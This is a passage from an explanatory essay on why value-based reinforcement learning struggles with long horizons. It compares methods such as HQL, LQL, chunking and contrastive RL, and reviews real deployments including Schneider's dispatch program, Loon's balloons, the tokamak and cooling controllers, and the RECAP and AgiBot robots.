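| 100 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 9.9 |

With perfect records, longer targets are always better. If each recorded action loses 0.01 points on average, the one-step target is best. The bias from these losses also grows in proportion to the horizon H, while random errors grow only with its square root, so imperfect records do more damage in longer tasks.

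Xu and colleagues confirmed this on the combination lock by replacing some recorded actions with wrong ones. Even when 88% of the 64-step recordings contained no mistakes, the 64-step method's values became badly wrong. The one-step method was unaffected by the mistakes but still had large errors on long locks.

### Chunks, inequalities and gates

Action chunking avoids this bias by treating several actions as one decision. The critic learns Q(s, a₁, …, a_k), the value of taking k particular actions in a row, and its target contains the rewards from exactly those actions. A chunk is simpler than an option because its actions are fixed in advance and don't depend on the states reached along the way.

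However, chunking makes the agent choose among many more possibilities. Each of the simulated humanoid's actions consists of 21 numbers, so a chunk of eight actions has 168. Xu and colleagues' agents picked the best of four randomly proposed chunks, which cover very little of that space. Chunking reached 100% on the task of moving two cubes but scored 0% in both humanoid mazes.

Chunking can also help for reasons unrelated to value errors. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained robots by imitation, with no value function. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that chose 25 at a time worked much better. An improvement from chunking therefore doesn't prove that the values have become more accurate.

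Long-horizon Q-Learning (LQL), which Armaan Abraham and colleagues published in 2026, keeps one-step targets but adds a check over longer periods. In an environment without randomness, an optimal agent can do at least as well as the recorded one did, so correct values must satisfy

Q∗(sₜ, aₜ) ≥ rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿ V∗(sₜ₊ₙ)

LQL penalises the critic when its values break inequalities of this kind. A poor action in the recorded data does little harm, because it lowers the right-hand side and makes the inequality easier to satisfy. But the inequality sets only a lower bound, so it can't by itself correct a value that is too high. If outcomes are partly random, a lucky recording can also set the bound too high.

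Xu and colleagues' own method, HQL, decides at each recorded action whether to extend the target. It draws a few alternative actions from a policy that imitates the data. If the critic rates the recorded action at least as highly as the best alternative, the gate c is 1 and the target continues through it. Otherwise c is 0 and the target stops there:

Yₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) + γ cₜ₊₁ ( Yₜ₊₁ − Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) )

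The first two terms are the ordinary one-step target. The last term uses the rest of the recording to correct the critic's current estimate. In the shop owner's case, the gate would ideally stop the target before the month of closure and use an estimate of what a sensible owner could have earned instead.

The comparison covered six groups of simulated robot tasks lasting 500 to 4,000 steps. The agents first learned from records, then practised in the simulator for a million steps.

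| Average success rate | From records alone | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Action chunking | 21% | 45% |
| LQL | 34% | 62% |
| HQL | 40% | 74% |
| HQL with chunks | 41% | 81% |

Ordinary 8-step targets reached 49% after practice. HQL without the gate did worst on average of the methods tested, so HQL's performance depended on the gate.

HQL worked well although it barely shortened the chain. Of its targets, 77% covered only one step, 17% covered two and none covered more than six, so the average was below 1.5 steps. By the square-root rule, this should reduce the error at the start by less than a fifth, which seems too little to explain the gain. Xu and colleagues think the improvement comes from choosing the right targets to extend.

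The gate relies on the critic to recognise good actions, so a critic that overrates a bad action will let the target run through it. The number of alternatives also matters. In one test, comparing each recorded action with 16 alternatives instead of 4 reduced the average success rate from 60% to 46%, because few recorded actions beat all 16.

Xu and colleagues then tried HQL with 25-action chunks on eight tasks from OCBench, Park and Levine's robot benchmark. After practice, HQL averaged 82%, compared with 53% for 100-step targets and 46% for 200-step targets. The 200-step targets did worse than the 100-step targets on seven of the eight tasks, which fits the bias formula. But Xu and colleagues ran each method only once per task.

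### Splitting the journey in half

Divide-and-conquer methods change the shape of the chain. If an agent knows how far it is from A to B and from B to C, it can add the distances to estimate how far it is from A to C. Writing d(s, g) for the smallest number of steps from state s to goal g, the shortest route passes through the best halfway state w:

d(s, g) = min over w of ( d(s, w) + d(w, g) )

A recursive method can split each half again. A path of 1,024 steps then takes ten rounds of doubling, while one-step TD needs 1,024 updates in a row. Park and others applied this idea in Transitive RL (2025) and reported better results than earlier methods on long goal-reaching tasks.

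Whether halving reduces the error depends on what kind of errors the network makes. If it underestimates every target by 1%, a one-step learner calculates each distance as 0.99 × (1 + the next distance), so its estimates never exceed 99 steps, however long the journey is. Halving applies the 1% reduction only ten times to a journey of 1,024 steps, giving an estimate of 926 steps.

If the network instead makes an error of fixed size at each addition, halving leaves the total error about the same. Putting the journey together still takes 1,023 additions, and all their errors end up in the total. Halving is much faster, though, because it takes ten rounds instead of 1,024.

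The search for the best halfway state favours states whose distances the network underestimates, much as the maximum in Q-learning favours actions whose values are overestimated. These methods also need the goal to be a state the agent can reach. A goal like "run a good repair shop" is hard to split into the distance to a halfway state and the distance from there.

### Contrastive learning without TD

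Contrastive reinforcement learning avoids bootstrapping altogether. The network sees a state and an action from the records, together with a second state that either came later in the same recording or was picked at random, and it learns to tell which. Its ideal output is

f(s, a, g) = log Q^MC(s, a, g) + C(g)

Q^MC is the Monte Carlo value of the recorded behaviour for goal g. C(g) doesn't depend on the action, so the agent can use f to compare actions. No estimate is used as a target for another, so errors don't pass from one estimate to the next.

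In Park and colleagues' maze, contrastive learning succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 36% for the better of the two standard TD methods, although its results varied widely between runs. But it learns how good an action is if the program that made the recordings carries on as usual, not if the agent acts well afterwards. In the puzzle recordings, that program presses buttons at random and seldom solves the puzzle, which may be why contrastive learning succeeded only 12% to 19% of the time there. TD learning was designed to solve this problem by combining good parts of different recordings.

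### Evidence that value-based training scales

Other researchers have found that value-based methods respond well to more computing power. Oleh Rybkin and colleagues showed in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) that small training runs can predict how much data and computation larger ones will need. They varied σ, the number of updates for each step of experience. The amount of data needed to reach a given score roughly followed

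D(σ) = D_min + (β/σ)^α

where D_min, α and β depend on the task and the score. For example, if D_min is 100,000 steps, α is 1 and β is 400,000, an agent that makes one update per step needs 500,000 steps of experience. An agent that makes four updates per step needs only 200,000, although it makes 800,000 updates in total. A developer can therefore save on experience by spending more on computation, which is useful if experience comes from a real robot.

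In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025), Preston Fu and colleagues varied the size of the network and found that larger batches made small critics less accurate but didn't have this effect on large ones. A developer who tested only small networks might wrongly conclude that value learning can't benefit from more computation.

Jesse Farebrother and colleagues showed in 2024 that critics improve more with size if they learn by classification. The network assigns probabilities to ranges of possible values instead of predicting a single number, which makes it less sensitive to noisy targets.

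These findings don't contradict *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, because the two studies concern different horizons. Rybkin's team used simulated control tasks such as running and balancing, where episodes usually last at most 1,000 steps and a typical γ of 0.99 gives a discount horizon of 100. Their formula predicts how much an agent needs for a task it can already learn, not what happens when the task becomes ten times as long. Aviral Kumar and Sergey Levine worked on both studies.

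Classification hasn't removed the effect of the horizon either. Park and colleagues tried Farebrother's version early on and saw no significant improvement. A related loss that treats the value as a probability of success did help, and they used it in SAC+BC and SHARSA. Every method in the OCBench comparison used classification, yet average success rates ranged from 46% to 82% depending on the targets.

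### Whether the repairs remove the growth

Most of these repairs reduce the error but don't stop it from growing with the length of the task. Suppose every target covers 50 steps, the records are perfect and the loss is 0.01. The error at the start is then about 1 for a task of 5,000 steps and about 10 for a task of 500,000 steps. Without the repair, the errors would be about 7 and 71. The repair makes the error about seven times smaller in both cases, but the error still grows tenfold when the task is 100 times longer. Park also concludes that most ways of shortening the horizon help only by a constant factor.

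To keep the error at 1 in the longer task, each target would have to cover 5,000 steps. Either the recorded actions would have to be nearly perfect for all 5,000 steps, or the agent would have to treat those actions as a single decision. Two-level methods such as SHARSA face the same choice, since they must either make more high-level decisions or set subgoals further away. Adding more levels might solve this, but Park and colleagues list finding a simple way to do so as an open question. Halving comes closest to stopping error from growing with the horizon, but only for some kinds of error and only for goals with a defined distance.

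Theory doesn't rule out a better way to learn values over long horizons. When a task has few enough states to list in a table, some algorithms need hardly any more data as the horizon grows, so a long task of this kind isn't necessarily hard to learn. Nobody has yet shown the same for a neural network in a large world.

Postponing the problem might still be enough for some goals. A shop owner who makes one important decision a week makes 520 in ten years, and independent errors over 520 steps add up to only about 23 times the error of one step. But weekly decisions provide less data, so the error at each step could be much larger. Ten thousand shops with ten years of records would supply 5.2 million weeks, while SHARSA still failed to learn the cube task from a billion steps.

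### From robot tasks to open-ended goals

The longest OCBench tasks that Xu and colleagues used last 5,000 steps, or 100 seconds at the robot's 50 steps a second. Choosing actions in chunks of 25 makes that 200 decisions. This is above Park's rough limit of 100, but he was counting meaningful decisions, and half a second of arm movement hardly counts as one. These experiments test fine control over a minute or two and involve little of what makes a year of running a business hard to plan.

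The negative results apply to open-ended real-world goals better than the positive ones do. Park and colleagues gave their agents exact states, clear goals and a billion steps of relevant data, and one-step TD learning still failed. An agent learning from a town's business records would have none of these advantages, but it might have others, such as pretrained knowledge and data from people who were trying to succeed. Park and colleagues' agents started with no knowledge and learned from programs that acted at random, so their failure doesn't show that a pretrained agent would fail.

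The successes depend on conditions that open-ended goals rarely meet. HQL needed a million steps of practice to raise its average from 40% to 74%, and its score on the giant maze for a simulated four-legged robot from 1% to 87%. The simulator let the agent fail as often as necessary and signaled exactly when it had reached the goal.

Even in robotics, the source of the data matters. Park and Levine point out that earlier benchmarks used data from programs that moved the robot more randomly than a person would, often at the limits of what it could do. Human demonstrations stay close to a few smooth paths, and each movement depends on earlier ones as well as on the current position. OCBench imitates these properties, which makes HQL's results there more relevant to real robots. But its data still come from programs, and records of people running businesses could differ from them in ways that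 nobody has tested.

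## What happened when value-based methods left the simulator

Outside a simulator, someone may have to clean up after a failed attempt before the agent can try again, for example when a robot spills coffee on an espresso machine. Companies have still used value-based methods in haulage, ballooning, cooling and robotics. Usually the agent had practised in a simulator first, or people had recorded much of the behaviour it needed.

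### What a driver in Dallas is worth

Schneider National, an American haulage company, had over 6,000 long-distance drivers who often spent two weeks or more away from home. A dispatcher who sent a driver from Chicago to Dallas had to think about how he would get back. Simão, George and colleagues (2010), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming Captures Fleet Operations for Schneider National*, describe a program that makes such decisions with learned values. (Approximate dynamic programming is the operations researchers' name for methods much like reinforcement learning.)

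The state describes each driver by 15 attributes, such as location, home town and hours driven that day. The actions assign drivers to loads. The reward is the revenue from the loads minus the cost of moving the trucks, with bonuses and penalties for things like late deliveries and weekends at home.

A driver handles about 12 loads a month. With five loads to choose from each time, a single driver has about 240 million possible months. The program looks only one load ahead and picks the assignments with the highest total of

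reward for the load + v(a′)

where a′ is the driver's attributes after the delivery and v is the learned value of such a driver for the rest of the month. Suppose a Chicago driver can earn $1,500 on a load to Dallas or $1,200 on one to Milwaukee. If a driver like him is then worth $2,000 in Dallas and $2,600 in Milwaukee, he should go to Milwaukee. To learn v, the program simulates a month of dispatching with random orders and travel times, updates the values and starts the month again.

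Schneider wanted a realistic imitation of its dispatchers for testing new company rules, not a replacement for them. The earlier technical paper, *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Large-Scale Fleet Management*, gives the goal as matching the company's operating statistics rather than finding a better solution. Learned values made the imitation more realistic because dispatchers think ahead. With every value set to zero, the program assigned one class of drivers loads of the wrong average length, and learning the values corrected this. Simão and colleagues found no evidence that the program outperformed the dispatchers.

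The financial gains came from decisions managers made using the program's results. Managers had approved a plan to give drivers more time at home, but the program estimated that it would cost $30 million a year. They found an alternative that kept 93% of the flexibility for about $6 million. They also used the learned values to decide where to hire, which Schneider estimated was worth $5 million a year. To check those values, Simão and colleagues took each of 20 driver types, added ten drivers of that type to the simulation, and measured the difference. The learned value fell within the simulation's 95% confidence interval for 18 of the types. INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations researchers, reported that Schneider was still using the program in 2010, about two years after its introduction.

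The reward was harder to write than you might expect from the revenue figures. Drivers who work in pairs need long trips to earn enough, but they can take a short one now and then if their average stays high. A fixed penalty for short trips can't allow for this, for the same reason that no fixed reward could make the repair shop fair to Ann and Ben. The researchers added a penalty that applies only when the running average drifts from the company's past figures.

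### Balloons over the Pacific

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. The balloons could control only their altitude, so they steered by moving up or down into different winds. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) trained a controller to keep a balloon within 50 km of a fixed point. The controller's inputs included the balloon's power supply and uncertain estimates of the surrounding winds, because a balloon can measure the wind only at its own location.

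The controller used a form of Q-learning to learn from tens of millions of simulated flight hours. In *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020), Loon's chief technology officer put the number of possible decision sequences at about 3⁹⁶⁰. Each sequence of 960 decisions would cover two days of flying at one decision every three minutes, the interval used in a public simulator of the task.

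Loon compared the controller with StationSeeker, which its engineers had refined over many years. In a 39-day test over a part of the Pacific where StationSeeker was known to do very well, the learned controller flew a group of balloons for nearly 3,000 hours. It kept them in range more often than StationSeeker did and used less power. StationSeeker moved balloons quickly towards the target, but they often overshot it and had to turn back. The learned controller mostly let them drift anywhere within range, which left more power for the communications equipment.

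After the test, Loon used the learned controller in its normal operations. Alphabet closed Loon in 2021 because it couldn't make the business profitable. Engineers could define and simulate the problem of keeping a balloon within 50 km of a point, but not the problem of finding a profitable market for balloon internet.

Bellemare and colleagues wrote that forecast errors, sparse wind measurements and the need for quick decisions ruled out conventional control techniques. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim by giving a planner the same wind information as Loon's controller. The planner chooses the balloon's height changes with model-predictive control and has no learned value function.

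In simulation, the planner kept the balloon in range up to 24% longer, or 1.8 extra hours a day, which implies an increase from about 7.5 hours to 9.3. It worked well even with simplified models of the wind and the balloon. But it needs more computation for each decision than Loon's controller, which did most of its computation in training, and Pasetsky and colleagues didn't fly a real balloon. Still, their result means that Loon's success over StationSeeker is evidence that learned values work, but not that the task required them.

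### Plasma and cooling plants

In a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion reactor, magnetic coils have to hold a plasma hotter than the sun's core away from the walls. In a 2022 *Nature* paper, Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center described a learned controller for these coils. It read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. Its reward measured how closely the plasma matched a target position, current and shape.

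The researchers trained the tokamak controller in a simulator with a critic, which could be large and slow because only the small policy network had to run on the machine. On the real tokamak, the policy held plasmas in several shapes and kept two separate plasmas going at once for a fifth of a second. Its main advantage over conventional control was that engineers could specify a shape without designing a new set of controllers for it. These were single experiments on a research machine, each lasting a second or two at most, so they don't show how the controller would perform in routine operation.

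DeepMind's work on cooling Google's data centres ran for much longer. In 2016 it reported that a system that recommended settings to operators had cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. By 2018 a successor set the controls itself, and DeepMind put the average saving at about 30%. Every five minutes, its neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible settings would affect energy use and safety limits. The 2016 networks predicted temperatures and pressures only an hour ahead. Cooling is therefore a weak example of value-based planning, because the system needed good short-term predictions more than an estimate of the distant future.

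In 2022 Jerry Luo and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning cut energy use by about 9% and 13% in live experiments on two commercial cooling systems. The difference from Google's figures may depend as much on how well the old controls worked as on how well the new ones did.

### How RECAP turns values into labels

None of these systems had to handle objects like a crumpled shirt. Robots that do are hard to simulate, so developers usually train them to imitate people. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, added learned values to such a robot. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) started with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and improved it with a method called RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies").

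The robot has two arms and three cameras, and the model sends it 50 commands a second. The robot had 200 seconds to make a double espresso or fold a T-shirt, and up to 600 seconds to assemble a cardboard box, attach a label and stack it. A task can therefore take 10,000 to 30,000 commands. The model first outputs the next subtask as text, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and then sends the commands in chunks.

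After each attempt, a person records whether it succeeded. The reward is −1 for each step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. If the robot is going to succeed, the value of its situation is minus the number of steps it still needs.

A separate network learns to predict this value from the images and the instruction. It is trained on Monte Carlo returns, which avoids bootstrapping errors. The disadvantage is that it learns how well the recorded mixture of people and older robot policies would do from each situation, not how well the best policy would. Amin and colleagues accept this because they found the method simple and very reliable.

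RECAP then calculates the advantage of each recorded action:

A = rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊ₙ + V(sₜ₊ₙ) − V(sₜ)

Suppose the robot is making espresso and the network predicts that it needs another 100 seconds. It spends one second picking up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee. A good grasp lowers the prediction to 97 seconds, so the advantage is −1 − 97 + 100, or +2 seconds. A grasp at a bad angle raises the prediction to 130 seconds, so the advantage is −31 seconds. Physical Intelligence uses this case to explain credit assignment, since the robot fails when it tries to insert the portafilter, but the mistake was in the grasp.

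RECAP gives the policy a label for each action instead of these numbers. The label is "Advantage: positive" if the action's advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, given their labels. In use, the developers always give it the positive label, so it imitates the better actions.

For example, suppose 60% of recorded grasps are at a good angle. If 90% of the good grasps and 15% of the bad ones get a positive label, good grasps make up 0.54/(0.54 + 0.06), or 90%, of the positive examples. A policy that imitates those examples has improved from 60% to 90% good grasps. The developers can strengthen the effect with an exponent β:

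new policy ∝ old policy × (policy given a positive label / old policy)^β

This gives the 90% above with β = 1 and 98% with β = 2. But if no recorded attempt includes a good grasp, no choice of labels can produce one. A human operator can then take over and show the robot what to do, and RECAP labels every such correction positive.

### Thirteen hours of espresso

Amin and colleagues compared the result with the same model after it had learned from demonstrations of each task but before it had practised. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

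| Task | Time limit | Success rate after RECAP | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | over 90% | up by about half |
| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | below 90% | more than doubled |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | over 90% | more than doubled |
| Assemble, label and stack boxes | 600 s | about 90% for folding and for labelling | doubled |

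Failures on the laundry and espresso tasks fell by about half. In a stricter test, where a T-shirt's collar had to face up, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Physical Intelligence also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight and had a robot fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Another robot assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

The robots needed little practice compared with agents in simulators. In each of two rounds, they made 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and 960 at the boxes, 360 of them with human corrections. They learned quickly because the model had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

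The gains depended on the training method as well as the additional practice data. Training the policy on the same T-shirt data with PPO or a weighted form of imitation hardly improved it over the version without practice. The weighted method used advantages from the same value function, so how a developer uses the values matters as well as how accurate they are.

RECAP still needs people to judge attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. After training, the robot acts from the policy alone, without using the value function. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapted RECAP for humanoid robots in shops, also uses values only during training.

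### AgiBot's sixteen robots

RECAP avoids bootstrapping, so its success doesn't answer Park's objection to TD learning over long tasks. A system from the Chinese company AgiBot tests that objection more directly. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots, using a critic that learned by TD. Four tasks involved restocking a grocery shop. The other four, which included brewing tea and packing shoes, took three to five minutes, or 5,400 to 9,000 steps at 30 steps a second. The only reward was 1 point for success at the end.

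The maximum in Q-learning tends to pick actions with overestimated values, so the critic needs a replacement for it. Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict the distribution of values among the recorded actions in each state. They used a high point in this distribution as the value of the next state, or a lower point when the distribution was wide. This makes the target optimistic without relying on untried actions.

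They also shortened the chain of estimates. The critic scores chunks of actions, and in the first stage of training on the long tasks, each target covered ten chunks. During practice they went back to one chunk because longer targets worked less well. They suspect the long targets mixed the robot's actions with those of human operators, which would cause the kind of bias that Xu and colleagues found with imperfect records.

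| Method | Average score on the four long tasks |
|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.68 |
| Imitation with successful attempts added | 0.73 |
| RECAP, as implemented by AgiBot | 0.77 |
| AgiBot's method, from records alone | 0.79 |
| AgiBot's method, after four hours of practice | 0.91 |

This is good evidence that TD learning can help with tasks of several thousand steps on real robots. It is weaker evidence that TD is better than RECAP's Monte Carlo values. When trained only on recorded data, AgiBot's method scored about the same as RECAP. The improvement came with practice, when AgiBot's robots received an updated policy every 50 training steps. RECAP collects a batch of attempts before it retrains. The two methods also use the critic differently, and AgiBot ran RECAP on all the tasks at once, whereas Physical Intelligence had trained a specialist policy for each task.

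The comparison is also an independent check on RECAP. RECAP reduced the points lost under plain imitation by a little over a quarter, from 0.32 to 0.23. This is a smaller gain than Physical Intelligence had reported on its hardest tasks.

Human judges scored each of a task's five to eight stages separately, giving half a point for a stage with a minor flaw or a single retry, so a score of 0.91 doesn't mean that the robot finished 91% of its tasks. If each of six stages succeeded 91% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete all six in 57% of attempts. By the same calculation, the imitation policy would complete all six in 10% of attempts.

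Physical Intelligence's follow-up, *RL Token* (2026), also had trouble with long horizons. A robot practised precise tasks such as plugging in an Ethernet cable. When it chose actions in chunks of ten, it matched the original model's success rate in half as many steps. When it chose one action at a time, the value function couldn't pass the reward back over so many decisions.

Robots in commercial use don't necessarily get their skills from learned values. A partner of Physical Intelligence that packs online orders reports large improvements with each generation of the company's models up to π0.6, the version without RECAP. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, records only whether each attempt succeeded. Its general method does not specify whether the shared policy learns by reinforcement learning or by imitation.

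### What the successes have in common

In all these cases, people chose a narrow goal before the learning started. They could measure success soon after the agent acted, usually within minutes and at most a month later, in Schneider's simulation. The agents had a simulator, years of records or many hours of demonstrations to learn from. A mistake might waste a plasma experiment or spill coffee, but people could start again.

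Schneider is the hardest case to fit to this description, because running a fleet involves many conflicting goals. The program could handle them because the company already had skilled dispatchers, whose past results showed the researchers when the bonuses and penalties were wrong. A company trying something new would have no such results. Schneider also tested its ideas in simulation, where a bad policy did no harm.

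The robot results show that a simulator isn't essential. The robots learned instead from demonstrations, human corrections and practice on a task short enough to repeat hundreds of times. An owner can't repeat the first year of a repair shop hundreds of times, and a value function couldn't learn from demonstrations of how other people ran their shops which of their decisions had mattered.

Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee that learned values are the best choice, as Pasetsky and colleagues' balloon planner shows. A narrow goal, a clear score and a good simulator help nearly every method. The list is also drawn from published successes, and companies rarely write papers about controllers they abandoned, so the list may leave out conditions that can be learned only from failures.

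### Running for months and planning for minutes

Whether a deployment involved long-range planning depends on how far ahead the agent considered the consequences of its actions, not on how long it ran. A thermostat, for example, can run for thirty years without planning.

| System | Time between decisions | How far ahead it looked | How long it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider's program | varies, about 12 loads per driver a month | up to a month, in simulation | at least two years as a planning tool |
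| Loon's controller | about 3 minutes | about two days | 39-day test, then normal operations |
| Google's cooling system | 5 minutes | about an hour | months |
| π∗0.6 making espresso | 0.02 seconds | one drink, at most 200 seconds | 13 hours |
| AgiBot's robots on long tasks | 0.03 seconds | one task, 3 to 5 minutes | 4 hours of practice |

The espresso robot sent about 2.3 million commands in 13 hours, but its value function had learned to predict only the time left until the current drink was ready. If every attempt used the full 200 seconds, the robot did the same task 234 times. That takes reliability, which is commercially valuable, but the robot never had to consider the next drink while making the current one.

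This matters when an action has delayed effects. Limescale builds up in an espresso machine, and someone has to remove it every few months. Descaling would only delay the current drink, so a robot trained to finish each drink quickly would never learn to do it, however many drinks it made. A person could add descaling as a separate task, but then that person would be doing the long-range planning.

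Even a ten-minute task is long for current robots. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence presented a memory system as a way for its models to do complex tasks that take longer than that.

Schneider's program had the longest horizon in calendar time, but each driver's month contained only about 12 loads, well below Park's rough limit of 100 meaningful decisions. The number was that low because the program treated a journey of hundreds of miles as one step. Schneider's managers made the longer-term decisions themselves, using the program's values to decide where to hire and how much time at home to promise.
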